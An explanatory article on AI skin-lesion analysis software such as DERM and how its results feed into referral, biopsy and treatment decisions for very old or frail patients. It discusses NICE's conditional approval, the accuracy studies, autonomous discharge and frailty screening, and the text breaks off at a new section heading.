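# When AI flags cancer in an older patient: which decisions should stay with doctors

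## What an AI cancer result says and which decisions follow it

Image-reading AI for cancer is software that analyses a picture, such as a mammogram or a close-up of the skin, and returns a label or a score for how likely it is to show cancer. One reason for using it is a shortage of specialists. In England, GPs referred more than 650,000 people for urgent skin cancer checks in 2023/24, and 120,000 of them had no answer within the 28-day standard, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. Software that picks out the harmless lesions could shorten that queue. Deciding what to do about the cancerous ones is a separate problem, and it is hard when the patient is very old or frail and the cancer is growing slowly.

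Two invented patients each have a 9 mm skin lesion, which software labels as basal cell carcinoma from a photograph. Patient A is 92, has advanced dementia and lives in a care home. Her lesion is on her back and causes no symptoms. Patient B is 84 and lives independently. His lesion is beside the inner corner of his eye.

### What goes in and what comes out

DERM, a product used in the NHS, bases that label on little information. Made by the British company Skin Analytics, it analyses photographs of skin lesions taken with a phone camera alone or through a dermoscope, a magnifying lens that attaches to the phone. Skin Analytics' *Instructions For Use* (2026) describes three steps. The program checks that each picture shows skin and is of the expected type, rejects pictures that are too dark or blurred, and then classifies the lesion. The possible labels range from melanoma, the most dangerous,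 through squamous cell carcinoma and basal cell carcinoma to pre-cancers and several kinds of benign growth. A lesion that crosses the threshold for two conditions gets the more serious label.

An AI flag is a result labelling a lesion as probably cancer or pre-cancer. A hospital can have a clinician review the case after the software gives its result (a second read) or let the result take effect without clinician review (autonomous use). Skin Analytics permits both.

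DERM does not use the patient's age, the lesion's location or whether the lesion has changed, although the app through which a clinic sends its pictures may record them. It also assesses each lesion separately, even when the same patient has several. Skin Analytics' *Instructions For Use (For Patients)* (2026), written for people who check their own skin, adds that the result does not take symptoms or medical history into account. Some other programs use a few data fields, typically age and body site. These would distinguish A from B slightly, but would still leave out A's dementia, the medicines either patient takes, whether B can manage a dressing at home, and what either of them wants.

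A hospital can attach optional texts to a DERM result, including a reminder to consider urgent referral if the site or size of the lesion makes delay risky. The program has no information that B's lesion is next to his eye, so whoever reads the result has to take that into account.

Other devices give a score. DermaSensor, a handheld instrument that analyses light instead of photographs, returns either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further", the second with a number from 1 to 10. DermaSensor's *Device label* excludes lesions within 1 cm of the eye, so B could not use it. Innolitics' *DEN230008* (2024), which reproduces the US regulator's entry for the device, also rules it out as a replacement for biopsy or clinical decision making.

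### How much a flag proves

Two numbers describe the test itself. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that it flags, and specificity is the share of non-cancers that it clears. A patient with a flag in hand wants to know something else, namely how often a flag turns out to be cancer. That is the positive predictive value, and it depends on who comes through the door as well as on the software. These counts, for a clinic that sees 1,000 lesions, are invented:

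| | Cancer | Not cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 270 | 360 |
| Cleared | 10 | 630 | 640 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity here is 90 out of 100, or 90%, and specificity is 630 out of 900, or 70%. Yet only 90 of the 360 flagged lesions are cancer, a positive predictive value of 25%. The negative predictive value, the share of cleared lesions that are harmless, is 630 out of 640, or a little over 98%. In a clinic where 300 of the 1,000 lesions are cancer, the same software would flag 270 of the cancers and 210 of the harmless lesions, and the positive predictive value would rise to 56%.

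Real clinics are more like the first case. Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions*, note that dermatology services receive about 1.2 million referrals a year and confirm skin cancer in only a small minority. They put DERM's pooled sensitivity for any malignant lesion at 96.1% and its specificity at 65.4%, so DERM will flag many harmless lesions.

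A and B both have a "probable" basal cell carcinoma. Skin Analytics uses "probable" for any lesion type whose positive predictive value is above 30%, and "possible" below that, so most "probable" labels could be wrong. The word can mislead because most people would take it to mean more likely than not. The positive predictive value also describes the lesion type as a whole, and the chance that A's or B's lesion is cancer may differ from it.

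### The cancer behind the label

Basal cell carcinoma (BCC) is the most common skin cancer. It usually grows slowly into the tissue around it and very rarely spreads further. Wehner, in *Keratinocyte Carcinoma*, cites a Danish study of 126,627 patients in which 0.004% had metastases, which comes to about five people, and a death rate of 0.08 per 100,000 people per year. Older estimates of spread reach 0.55%, the upper figure that Junn, Shukla and colleagues (2020), in *Development of a patient decision aid*, quote, and even that is low for a cancer. The damage is local. About 37% of BCCs bleed, and others itch or hurt. (Bleeding also limits the software, since Skin Analytics tells patients not to submit a lesion that is bleeding.)

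BCC has three common types. Nodular BCC, 40% to 70% of cases, is a shiny or pearly pink bump, sometimes with visible blood vessels. Superficial BCC, roughly 20% to 30%, is a flat, red, often scaly patch that clinicians can mistake for eczema. The infiltrative and morpheaform types make up the rest and look like a pale scar. DERM gives all of them the same label.

The type matters because it helps decide whether a BCC counts as low-risk. Wehner reproduces the criteria of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a US guideline body. Under these criteria, a low-risk BCC is smaller than 2 cm and on the trunk or limbs, excluding the hands, feet and shins. It has clear borders, has not come back after earlier treatment, does not involve nerves and is of a type such as nodular or superficial. The patient must have a working immune system and no previous radiation at the site. Any BCC on the head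 or neck is high-risk whatever its size, so B's lesion is high-risk. A's lesion meets the low-risk criteria for size and position, but its low-risk status is provisional because nobody has examined it under a microscope. "Risk" here means the risk that the tumour returns after treatment, so it does not estimate what would happen to a 92-year-old whose tumour was left untreated.

### Too much diagnosis, too much treatment

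Suppose A's lesion is a BCC, and she dies of her dementia before it bothers her. The software was right and a biopsy would have confirmed it, but finding the cancer did her no good. This is overdiagnosis, which means finding a real cancer that would never have harmed the patient. In a false positive, by contrast, there is no cancer. Better software does not prevent overdiagnosis, and a more sensitive program may well produce more of it. Overdiagnosis is hard to see in one patient, because nobody knows at the time how long she will live, but it shows up more clearly in populations. *Global research landscape and trends of papillary thyroid cancer therapy* records that wider use of scans has turned up many more small, low-risk thyroid tumours without a similar rise in deaths.

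Overtreatment, which means treating when the burden exceeds the likely benefit, is a further step and can be avoided. Undertreatment means withholding treatment that would have helped, and B is the one at risk of it if someone decides from his age alone that he is too old to treat. Van Coile, Verhaeghe and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic dilemma of basal cell carcinoma in older adults*, think that both may be happening now. They cite a US figure of more than 100,000 people a year treated for a BCC in their last year of life.

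That figure does not prove that all those treatments were mistakes, because some of the tumours will have been bleeding or painful, and doctors cannot reliably predict which patients are in their last year of life. But it shows why timing matters. Treatment for BCC rarely extends life. It aims to spare the patient trouble from the tumour, so if the tumour causes none today, the benefit comes later, while the wound and the clinic visits come at once. The time to benefit is how long it takes before a patient is better off for having been treated.

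There are two ways to wait instead of treating now, and prostate cancer specialists distinguish them most carefully. Active surveillance means leaving the cancer untreated for now, with scheduled checks and triggers for treatment set in advance. *The Lancet Commission on prostate cancer* notes that this assumes the patient is fit enough for curative treatment if a trigger is met. Watchful waiting means not attempting a cure and treating the cancer only if it causes trouble. *The contemporary management of prostate cancer* reserves it for men expected to live less than five years.

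Writers on skin cancer use the two terms more loosely. Wehner's table of treatments puts both on one line, and *Complex Management of Basal Cell Carcinoma in a Frail Patient* pairs "watchful waiting" with an examination every three to six months, which a urologist might call surveillance. Junn and colleagues chose "watchful waiting" for their decision aid but acknowledged that the other term has a distinct meaning. The choice of term has practical consequences. *Postoperative Margin Management After Conventional Excision*, on facial skin cancers that surgeons have not fully removed, accepts surveillance for selected BCCs only with scheduled reviews, prompt biopsy of suspicious changes and a patient who knows the warning signs. If B put off surgery, he would need something similar. For A, watchful waiting in the strict sense could mean little more than having care staff who know to call if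 the lesion bleeds or starts to hurt her.

### The decisions in order

There are seven decisions to make between finding a suspicious lesion and ending follow-up. Some are mainly questions of fact that better evidence could in principle settle, but others also depend on values, so two sensible people with the same evidence may disagree.

1. Refer. Could this be cancer, and would delay do harm? That is mainly a question of fact. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidance for the NHS, advises routine referral for a suspected BCC and an urgent one only where something like site or size makes delay a particular concern, as Patient.info's *Basal cell carcinoma* relays. By that rule B has a case for the urgent route and A does not. The referral details that North Central London ICB's *Urgent Suspected Cancer* lists include performance status, a rating of how active a person is, which no photograph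 of a lesion supplies. For A there is a question of values even here, because a hospital trip may frighten her and change nothing.

2. Discharge or review. NICE describes DERM as working after a GP's referral. A benign label takes the patient off the urgent pathway with advice on what to watch for, and a cancer or pre-cancer label sends the case to a dermatologist, who reviews it remotely. Whether a given lesion is benign is a question of fact. How many missed cancers are acceptable in exchange for fewer needless appointments is one of values, and somebody has answered it before the first patient arrives, by choosing the threshold. Skin Analytics sets its standard targets at 95% sensitivity for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma and 90% for BCC, which looks like a judgement that a missed BCC matters less.

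3. Biopsy. Wehner is clear that diagnosing a BCC requires a pathologist to examine a tissue sample. What the tissue is, then, is a question of fact. Whether to cut depends on what anyone would do with the answer, and that brings in values. For B the type of BCC could change the operation. For A the case is weaker if nobody would treat a BCC anyway, though not empty: the label could be wrong in the dangerous direction, and squamous cell carcinoma spreads in between 1% and 2% of patients.

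4. Assess the patient. How long is this person likely to live, and how well would they cope with a procedure? Van Coile and colleagues list what bears on it: other illnesses, daily function, mental health, nutrition, medicines, home and family support. A structured check of these is a geriatric assessment, and it also picks up frailty, a reduced reserve that can turn a small stress into a large decline. These are mainly questions of fact, if uncertain ones. Age alone does not answer them, and B at 84 may have a good many years left.

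5. Discuss. The clinician explains the options, and the patient, or someone who speaks for the patient, explains what matters to them. This step is largely about values, but it goes wrong if the facts are wrong. In *Barriers and facilitators to mobile health and active surveillance use*, older patients who understood that BCC is low-risk were more open to surveillance, and mistaken beliefs, for example about the risk of spread, put others off. A refusal to wait can be a settled preference, or it can be a misunderstanding that five minutes' conversation would clear up.

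6. Treat or wait. Everything before feeds into this one, and it is a question of both kinds. The facts include the tumour's likely course, the time to benefit and the risks of each treatment. They do not fix how much a scar, six weeks of cream or the worry of an untreated cancer should weigh. Junn and colleagues found that the guidelines of the time relied mainly on the tumour's location, size and type, dealt only partly with frailty and life expectancy, and left patients' preferences out.

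7. Follow up. Whether the lesion has grown or begun to bleed is a question of fact, and a camera could help with it. How much growth should prompt treatment, and how many check-ups are worth the journey, are partly questions of values. The answers can also change after everyone has agreed on them. If A's lesion starts to bleed onto her clothes every day, leaving it alone may no longer be the kinder course.

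## Referral, discharge and biopsy: what software already decides

In parts of the NHS, the software DERM already makes one of these seven decisions by itself, which is to discharge patients whose lesions look benign. It can't decide alone what happens to patients whose lesions it flags, so A and B, whose lesions it flagged, would both see a dermatologist. A GP still has to decide whether to refer them in the first place, and the dermatologist whether to take a biopsy.

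### From the GP to the discharge letter

The GP examines the lesion and refers the patient if it might be cancer. According to NICE's *The technologies*, GPs used to refer all these patients to see a dermatologist in person, and they still do so for some, such as those with several suspicious lesions or a history of skin cancer. Others go to a teledermatology service, where a dermatologist assesses the lesion from pictures. Hospitals use DERM within that service.

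*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas and colleagues, 2023) followed patients along this route at hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk. Healthcare assistants or clinical photographers took the dermoscopic pictures, recorded each patient's history and consent, and checked whether DERM could assess the lesion. They excluded open ulcers, lesions wider than the 15 mm lens, lesions under hair, tattoos or scars, and anything on the palms, soles or genitals or under a nail. According to NICE's *Committee discussion*, about a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible. That quarter probably includes some of the BCCs that most need treating in older people, because a tumour that has grown for years may ulcerate or outgrow the lens.

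When a lesion crosses two thresholds, DERM gives it the more serious label, and this rule has a large effect on BCCs. In *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2024), Marsden, Kemos and colleagues ran DERM on 46 pathologist-confirmed BCCs, using the thresholds then used in clinics. It labelled 21 as BCC, 21 as melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma, and four as benign. An older patient with an ordinary BCC therefore has a fair chance of reaching the dermatologist labelled as having a more serious cancer.

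A BCC label is somewhat reassuring because it means the lesion scored below the thresholds for melanoma and SCC, which are more dangerous. The same study included eight melanomas and 13 SCCs, and DERM labelled none of them as BCC at those thresholds. But the sample is small. Even if DERM labelled one in ten of these dangerous cancers as BCC, there would be about a one in nine chance of seeing no such label among 21 cases.

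A patient leaves the urgent pathway only if DERM has assessed all their lesions and labelled every one benign. That patient may still need care for something else, such as a painful rash, and NICE's committee worried that these patients would just move to a slower queue. For everyone else, a hospital dermatologist reviews the pictures and history and chooses between discharge, a biopsy or surgery, and further follow-up.

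### NICE's conditions, and what has changed

*Recommendations*, which NICE published in May 2025, says hospitals may use DERM for three years while the company collects evidence, after which NICE will decide whether to recommend it for routine use. During that time a clinician should review the results of people with black or brown skin, and somebody has to keep checking the software's accuracy. Patients must give informed consent before a clinic uses AI in their care. A probably could not give it, so someone would have to decide on her behalf before the software assessed anything.

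The committee had originally asked for more research before any wider use. After complaints, a panel found that the committee had not followed NICE's own framework for early assessments, which weighs the likely benefits of adopting a technology against the risks while data is still being collected. The approval seems to rest more on a judgement about how much uncertainty the NHS should tolerate than on new accuracy data. The Independent's *New AI tool to spot skin cancer to be used in NHS* quoted the British Association of Dermatologists, which disagreed with the approval and wanted every patient to have some input from a dermatologist until there was better evidence.

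The condition about skin colour exists because there is little data on dark skin. Thomas and colleagues had final diagnoses for 94 lesions in people with the two darkest skin types. The only confirmed cancer was one BCC, and two lesions were pre-cancers. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* describes a platform that automatically sends these patients' benign results to a clinician, but this works only if staff record skin type. In Birmingham in 2021 and 2022, when recording was optional, staff left skin type blank for more than half of the lesions in the study.

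NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left its recommendations unchanged. It revised its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) and now asks for separate results for autonomous use and for use with a second read. NICE still considers evidence of DERM's own accuracy essential, but now considers a comparison with teledermatology only helpful. This loosens the requirements significantly, because a hospital that adopts DERM could usually have asked a dermatologist to look at similar pictures instead. The University of Southampton's *REAL-DERM* may still provide a comparison, as it will compare up to eight NHS teams that use DERM with up to eight that do not.

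Hospitals are already adopting DERM. Twenty-five trusts were using it in May, according to Digital Health's *Bradford Teaching Hospitals uses AI to detect skin cancer faster* (2026), and in October Skin Analytics (2026) announced that all 18 trusts in the South East of England would start using it from the autumn. In June the company launched DERM Zero in Europe (Skin Analytics, 2026). It gives an autonomous result in a GP surgery or pharmacy from an ordinary smartphone photograph, without a dermoscope. NICE's assessment, however, covers only patients whom a GP has already referred.

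### What the accuracy studies found

DERM had a sensitivity of 97% for skin cancer and 95% for melanoma in Skin Analytics' own NHS records, which NICE's committee cites. The records cover 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 of those were assessed by a recent version of DERM and had a known final outcome.

Marsden and colleagues ran a more controlled study at one London hospital. DERM and a dermatologist, who did not know DERM's answer, each judged 789 lesions from separate photographs. Thomas and colleagues reported on two successive versions of DERM in ordinary use, covering 8,571 lesions. NICE's committee also considered DERM-003, which compared DERM with dermatologists who saw the patient in person. HealthDay (2026) reported on the newest of these studies, which a Skin Analytics team presented to the American Academy of Dermatology in March 2026. The study tested a product called DERM+ on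 lesions that doctors had already chosen for biopsy.

| Study | Sensitivity, software | Sensitivity, dermatologist | Specificity, software | Specificity, dermatologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-003 | 96.0% | 93.8% (in person) | 45.0% | 77.4% (in person) |
| Marsden and colleagues, clinic thresholds | 94.0% | 97.0% (from pictures) | 73.3% | 71.9% (from pictures) |
| Thomas and colleagues, older version | 96.0% to 99.3% | not compared | 33.1% to 45.0% | not compared |
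| Thomas and colleagues, newer version | 98.9% to 100% | not compared | 60.6% to 64.8% | not compared |
| American Academy of Dermatology, 2026 | melanoma 93.7%, SCC 100%, BCC 99.2% | not compared | 24.4% | not compared |

NICE's committee quotes a higher specificity, 70.1% to 73.4%, for the newer version in ordinary use. This is the share of benign lesions that DERM labelled benign and so could discharge. The lower figures in the table also count pre-cancers among the lesions that DERM should not label as cancer.

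The sensitivities are all high, and the committee saw no evidence that DERM misses more cancers than dermatologists do. But neither study that compared them was designed to show that they are equally good. People with ties to Skin Analytics also wrote much of this evidence. Its employees were among the authors of both hospital studies, and one employee led the American study.

The company instead advertises that DERM "correctly rules out skin cancer 99.5% of the time". This figure is the negative predictive value, which depends heavily on how rare cancer is among the patients. Only about 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, so a clinic that cleared everyone without an examination would be right about 94% of the time.

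### Why specificity ranges from 24% to 73%

A test's specificity depends on which patients it is used on. For example, among 1,000 harmless lesions, 800 might look obviously harmless and 200 might look a lot like cancer. If software clears 85% of the obvious ones and 25% of the lookalikes, it clears 680 plus 50, or 730 in total, so its specificity is 73%. But if a dermatologist first sends home everyone with an obviously harmless lesion, only the 200 lookalikes remain, and the same software has a specificity of 25%.

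These numbers are invented, but something like this probably explains most of the 24.4% in the American study. Doctors had already decided to biopsy every lesion in it. Of the 992 that passed the image checks, 513 were cancers, and even the 479 that were not had looked suspicious enough to persuade a doctor. The result is therefore good evidence that DERM helps little with the harmless lesions doctors find hard to judge, but it provides little evidence of how many patients DERM could discharge from a GP's referrals.

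DERM's results also depend on its thresholds. When Marsden and colleagues set it to match the sensitivity of a typical dermatologist, it found 61 of 67 cancers and wrongly labelled 121 other lesions as cancer. At the more cautious clinic thresholds, it found two more cancers, one of them a melanoma, but wrongly labelled 72 more lesions.

In the same study, dermatologists discharged 35 lesions that DERM labelled as cancer at the clinic thresholds. These lesions were counted as harmless because of the dermatologists' decisions, and nobody followed the patients up. If any was cancer, the dermatologist's miss was counted as a false alarm by DERM.

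All this makes it risky to apply one clinic's figures to another, and riskier still to apply them to very old patients. The median age in the London study was 51. About one in eight of the lesions in Birmingham and West Suffolk came from patients aged 80 or over, but the main results pool all ages. Older skin tends to have more sun damage and more crusty growths that look suspicious, so DERM may well flag a larger share of harmless lesions in patients like A and B.

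### Removing the second reader

In Birmingham and West Suffolk, dermatologists working with Skin Analytics checked every case that DERM proposed to discharge. NICE's committee reports that they overturned 40% to 50% of the proposals. In the detailed counts, the share ranges from 36% to 49% depending on the hospital and the DERM version, with 1,317 of 3,344 proposed discharges overturned in total.

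Among those 1,317 patients, the hospitals found 12 skin cancers, or roughly one for every 110 reversals. All 12 were in cases assessed by the older version of DERM. Hospital dermatologists later discharged more than a third of the overturned cases. Thomas and colleagues took roughly the view that the second readers were too cautious and did little except send patients back to the hospital queue. They argued that the results supported dropping the second read for low-risk lesions.

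Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) questioned the findings of that study in a *Commentary*. They noted that DERM had not assessed about a quarter of the 14,500 cases and that the paper did not break down the reasons. They also noticed that the recorded rate of skin cancer in Birmingham fell from 15.9% in the first phase to 8.0% in the second, with a similar drop in West Suffolk. A new version of the software should not change how many patients have cancer. Anderson and colleagues suspected that many patients in the second phase were still waiting for a biopsy or its result, so their cancers were missing from the data. If they are right, the finding of no cancers among the newer version's proposed discharges is weaker than it looks. I think this objection is serious, though it does not show that DERM missed any cancers.

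A review for NICE estimated that if DERM alone finds 95% of cancers, adding a second read by a clinician would raise that to about 98%. Skin Analytics estimates that using DERM without the second read saves about 900 dermatologist appointments and £60,000 for a hospital with 10,000 urgent referrals a year. At a cancer rate of 6%, those referrals include 600 cancers, of which DERM alone would miss 30 and DERM with a second reader 12. Dropping the second read could therefore mean up to 18 more missed cancers, or up to one for every 50 appointments saved. Other patients need those appointments, some of them for cancer, so dropping it is not obviously wrong, but accuracy studies can't settle whether the saved appointments justify the missed cancers.

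Most of the extra misses would probably be BCCs, like all four cancers that DERM cleared at clinic thresholds in the London study. DERM applies the same threshold to A and B, although a missed BCC might do A no harm and could even spare her an operation, while B could lose some of the tissue around his eye.

The largest report on autonomous use came in autumn 2026, at the congress of the European Academy of Dermatology and Venereology. Lucy Thomas of Imperial College London and colleagues described 8,391 patients at two hospital sites, according to HealthDay (2026). Of the patients asked, 86% agreed to let the software decide. The software labelled 37% of cases at one site and 32% at the other as fit for discharge. After exclusions, 31% and 25% were discharged without a clinician's review. Dermatologists reviewing images discharged about another quarter. Between 26% and 29% of patients had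 a biopsy, compared with 43% when dermatologists saw patients in person. The team estimated that this saved 2,851 hours of clinicians' time, which is about 20 minutes per patient.

The team described missed cancers as rare and found no harm during the available follow-up. This is encouraging for melanoma and SCC if the follow-up was long enough, but less so for BCC, because a patient whose slow-growing tumour the software has cleared may not return for a year or more.

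### Whether to refer a very frail patient

The referral rules mainly help a GP decide whether a lesion could be cancer. They help much less in deciding whether a particular patient would gain from finding out. NICE includes a general statement that its guidance does not override a clinician's responsibility to decide according to the patient's circumstances. A GP who has a reason for keeping A out of the urgent pathway is therefore using the guidance as NICE intended.

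The reason has to come from what the referral would lead to. If A's lesion looks like a slow-growing BCC, does not bother her and would not be treated anyway, an urgent referral means a journey, a photography session among strangers and perhaps a second journey for a biopsy. Each step leads to the next, and nobody may ask whether she should be there. The 28-day standard does not help, because it measures how quickly a hospital diagnoses cancer or rules it out, and deciding that a diagnosis would be useless does neither.

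The opposite danger is that a GP who hears "92, dementia, care home" could stop looking and leave a painful, fast-growing cancer untreated. GPs are not skin specialists, and Thomas and colleagues note that about a quarter of melanomas turn up in routine referrals or follow-up appointments. One response in NICE's *Consultation comments and responses* claims that a third of melanomas and SCCs are on non-urgent pathways and that the delays fall disproportionately on older, Black and Asian patients. The response was arguing for DERM, so the figure needs checking, but the concern is reasonable.

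For A, the GP should probably examine the lesion and send a good photograph, taken at the care home, to a dermatologist for advice. This puts very little burden on her, and the dermatologist could catch a mistake by the GP. If the dermatologist agrees that it looks like a slow BCC, the GP can record why A is not going to hospital and tell the staff which changes to report. B should go to hospital because he is fit enough to benefit and his lesion is in a place where delay could mean a larger operation.

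DERM Zero could make this harder. A relative might take A's photograph to a pharmacy and come back with a cancer flag before any doctor had considered her case. The GP would then have to justify leaving alone a lesion that software had marked as suspicious, which is more uncomfortable than never having referred it, even though A's interests are the same.

### Whether to take a biopsy

In a biopsy, a clinician numbs the skin and removes part or all of the lesion for a pathologist to examine. Marsden and colleagues allow 20 minutes for removing part of it and 45 for removing all of it. Most people cope with this easily, but it is much worse for a patient who does not understand why a stranger is hurting her and who will pull at the dressing afterwards.

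A biopsy is worth that burden only if the result could change what is done. Doctors can check this beforehand by listing the possible results and what they would do about each. Suppose a dermatologist examines A's lesion and thinks there is a 95% chance that it is a BCC or harmless and a 5% chance that it is an SCC. If A's doctors and family would leave a BCC alone but remove an SCC, the biopsy has a 5% chance of changing her care. They then have to weigh that against the 95% chance that it would distress her without changing her care. If A were in her last weeks and they would leave either cancer alone, the biopsy would change nothing, however uncertain the diagnosis.

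It may also be sensible to remove A's whole lesion at once, since it is only 9 mm wide and on her back, and she would get both a diagnosis and treatment in one appointment. But that is a decision to treat her, and her doctors should justify it as treatment rather than as a test.

B's case is easier, because the result would affect his operation.

Wehner's rule that a BCC diagnosis needs tissue makes sense for a patient who is about to have treatment like B's. A clinical diagnosis, made by examination without a tissue sample, can be enough for a decision to leave a lesion alone. The lesion should look typical of BCC to someone experienced with a dermoscope and should have changed slowly, if at all. Knowing the type of BCC should make no difference to the plan, and someone must be ready to examine the lesion again.

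The London study gives some idea of how well dermatologists judge lesions from pictures. They suspected BCC or melanoma in 38 of the 46 BCCs and something milder in the other eight. They correctly identified only nine of the 13 SCCs, but sent all 13 for an urgent biopsy or appointment. They were better at recognising that a lesion was dangerous than at identifying it, and recognising danger matters most for A. However, they sent one of the eight melanomas to the clinic for BCCs.

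SCC is the most likely of the dangerous alternatives. It can grow noticeably over weeks or months. A firm, tender, crusted lump that is getting bigger needs a biopsy or removal even in many frail patients, because it may become painful or ulcerate even if the patient has only a year to live.

Melanoma spreads more readily than BCC, so a dark or changing lesion should not wait because someone assumes it is a pigmented BCC. Four of the eight melanomas in the London study had not yet grown below the top layer of the skin, and a melanoma at that stage may stay there for years in an old person. That could be a reason to treat a 92-year-old gently, but only after doctors have found out what she has.

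Merkel cell carcinoma is the skin cancer that software is worst placed to recognise. It is rare and aggressive, occurs mostly in older people, and often appears as a painless red or purple lump that grows within weeks and spreads early. Marsden and colleagues give a UK rate of 0.62 cases per 100,000 people a year, against 387 for all skin cancers, or about one skin cancer in 600. DERM has no label for it. NICE's *Safety considerations* warns that tools of this kind could miss rare skin cancers because nobody has tested them on every type. DERM labelled 16 of the 19 rare cancers in Birmingham and West Suffolk as melanoma or SCC, which would have sent those patients to a dermatologist, but it labelled the other three as benign. The best clue to a Merkel cell carcinoma is often that the lump appeared within the last month, which a doctor learns by asking the patient or the care staff.

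### When better detection creates more decisions

The Mayo Clinic has tested a program called DEXI, which scores skin lesions from 0 to 10 for how likely they are to be cancer. HealthDay (2026) describes a study of 261 lesions in 178 patients, in which DEXI picked out almost 94% of the cancers and cleared about 75% of the non-cancerous lesions. The researchers suggested a score of 3.0 as a possible threshold to help decide between biopsy and monitoring. They based it on the same 261 lesions, so it still needs testing on others.

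The score does not reflect the patient's age, medicines or any previous melanoma, all of which bear on whether to do a biopsy. Drugs that suppress the immune system make SCC more likely and more dangerous, and blood thinners make any cut bleed more. A score of 4 might be a good reason for a biopsy in a man of 50 who has had a melanoma, but a poor one in A. A higher score also does not mean a more dangerous cancer. Skin cancers averaged 7.8 in the study, while melanomas, the most dangerous of them, averaged 6.0. A BCC on A's back could easily score higher than a melanoma, even if the BCC was harmless in practice. Jenny Link, the study's senior researcher, said that doctors should not use the score on its own.

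Other researchers are using AI to look for BCCs that are invisible to the naked eye. Line-field confocal optical coherence tomography (LC-OCT) scans show the skin below the surface in microscopic detail, and software colours the areas that are likely to be BCC. SciTechDaily reports on an August 2026 study by Moritz Ronicke and colleagues, in which 150 people at increased risk had their normal-looking facial skin scanned. The scans flagged 18 lesions. Biopsies confirmed 15 as BCC, in 14 patients, and one as a pre-cancer. Two patients declined a biopsy. The reported positive predictive value of 83.3% counts the two unbiopsied lesions as false positives. Of the 16 lesions biopsied, 15 were BCC. The number of tumours the scans missed is unknown.

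Ronicke argues for looking because a doctor can sometimes treat an early BCC with a cream, where a later one would need surgery. That is a real advantage on the face, and someone like B, with years ahead of him, might be glad of it. But most of the hidden tumours were superficial, and the study did not leave them alone to see how many would ever have caused trouble. In patients with a short life expectancy, very few might. The scan is still too slow for routine use. If it becomes quick and cheap, about one in eleven people like those in the study will learn that they have a cancer they could not see or feel, and each will need a doctor's help to decide whether to do anything about it.

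## Assessing frailty and life expectancy

Questionnaires and rating scales can help a doctor estimate how long a patient is likely to live and how well they would cope with treatment. Most take only a few minutes. But their estimates are much more accurate for groups of patients than for any one patient, and different tools often give conflicting results for very old people.

### Why age is a poor guide

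A woman of 92 has, on average, fewer years left than a man of 84, but people of the same age differ so much that the average is little help with any one of them. *Frailty as a determinant of surgical morbidity, adjuvant therapy feasibility, and survival* covers 274 patients in their eighties who had surgery for stomach or bowel cancer. Their average age was 83.4 in the low-frailty group, 82.5 in the medium and 83.1 in the high, so a surgeon could not have guessed a patient's group from age alone. *From frailty to decision* covers 273 older people with digestive cancers. The median age was 81 for those who were not frail and 84 for those who were severely frail.

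The same seems to hold for skin cancer. Dermatology Times' *Age Is Not Sole Predictor of Post-Surgical Outcomes in Older Patients with BCC* (2022) reports on a study led by Marieke van Winden that followed 539 people aged 70 or over after surgery for a basal cell carcinoma (BCC) on the head or neck. Thirty-five of them died, none from the BCC. Other illnesses and needing help with tasks such as shopping or managing money predicted death, but age did not. This suggests that age adds little once a doctor knows about a patient's other illnesses and ability to manage daily tasks. The study does not prove that age is irrelevant, because few people died and surgeons had already judged all the patients fit for an operation.

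Some researchers have nevertheless built age into their definition of limited life expectancy. Van Coile and colleagues describe a study that applied the term to anyone who was over 85 or had several serious illnesses. Slightly more than half of these patients were still alive five years later. By that definition, B will have a limited life expectancy in two years, even if his health stays the same.

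### The screen and the fuller assessment

The usual procedure is to screen everyone briefly, carry out a fuller geriatric assessment if the screen is positive, and then estimate survival. The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) recommends roughly this in its global guideline for clinics with little or no access to geriatric specialists, *Geriatric Assessment* (Bergerot, Temin and colleagues, 2025). The guideline covers people aged 65 or over with cancer, and its main recommendations concern those having drug treatment. At a minimum, it recommends a screening questionnaire called the G8.

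The G8 has eight items and a maximum score of 17, and lower scores are worse. Patients lose points for eating less, losing weight, being thin, not leaving the house, having dementia or depression, and taking more than three medicines a day. They also lose points if they do not think their health is better than that of other people their age. Patients under 80 get two points for age, those aged 80 to 85 get one, and those over 85 get none. The guideline treats a score of 14 or less as a positive screen. An 86-year-old who takes four medicines can score no more than 14, so she will screen positive even if she is otherwise well.

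Another common screen, the Vulnerable Elders Survey (VES-13), runs from 0 to 10, and a score of 3 or more is positive. It gives one point for being 75 to 84 and three for being 85 or over, so everyone in the older group screens positive on age alone. Fair or poor health adds one point, and difficulty with physical tasks such as kneeling or walking a quarter of a mile adds up to two. Needing help with any of five daily tasks, such as bathing or shopping, adds four.

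Both screens are therefore partly measures of age, and they are poor at separating frail from fit patients among the oldest. They also give different results from each other. *Frailty and outcomes in adults undergoing systemic anticancer treatment* (Pearce, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 58 papers on frailty and cancer drugs. In one group of 170 patients with digestive cancers, the G8 flagged 74% and the VES-13 flagged 29%.

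B shows how this can happen. Suppose he had a heart attack ten years ago, has diabetes, takes four tablets a day and finds heavy housework difficult. He eats well, goes out every day and thinks his health is about as good as that of other men his age. On the G8, he loses one point for his age, one for his tablets and one for not rating his health as better than other people's. This leaves him with 14, a positive screen. On the VES-13, he gets one point for age and one for the housework, so he scores 2, a negative screen. When he turns 85, his VES-13 score will rise to 4 and that screen will be positive too.

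A positive screen means only that the patient should have a fuller assessment. Whoever carries it out should also act on the problems they find. A geriatrician or a trained nurse can do the assessment, and some of it can be done by video. Bergerot and colleagues cite a Brazilian trial in people with advanced cancer, in which remote assessment and support improved physical function, mood and quality of life. Remote care might suit A, who could stay in her care home with staff who know her.

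Many people with a 9 mm skin lesion don't need a full assessment. Van Winden recommends screening for frailty in skin clinics and consulting a geriatrician or home care physician only if needed. A dermatologist could probably resolve the disagreement between B's two screens by asking him how he got to the clinic, who does his shopping and whether he has fallen recently.

### Scales of function and illness

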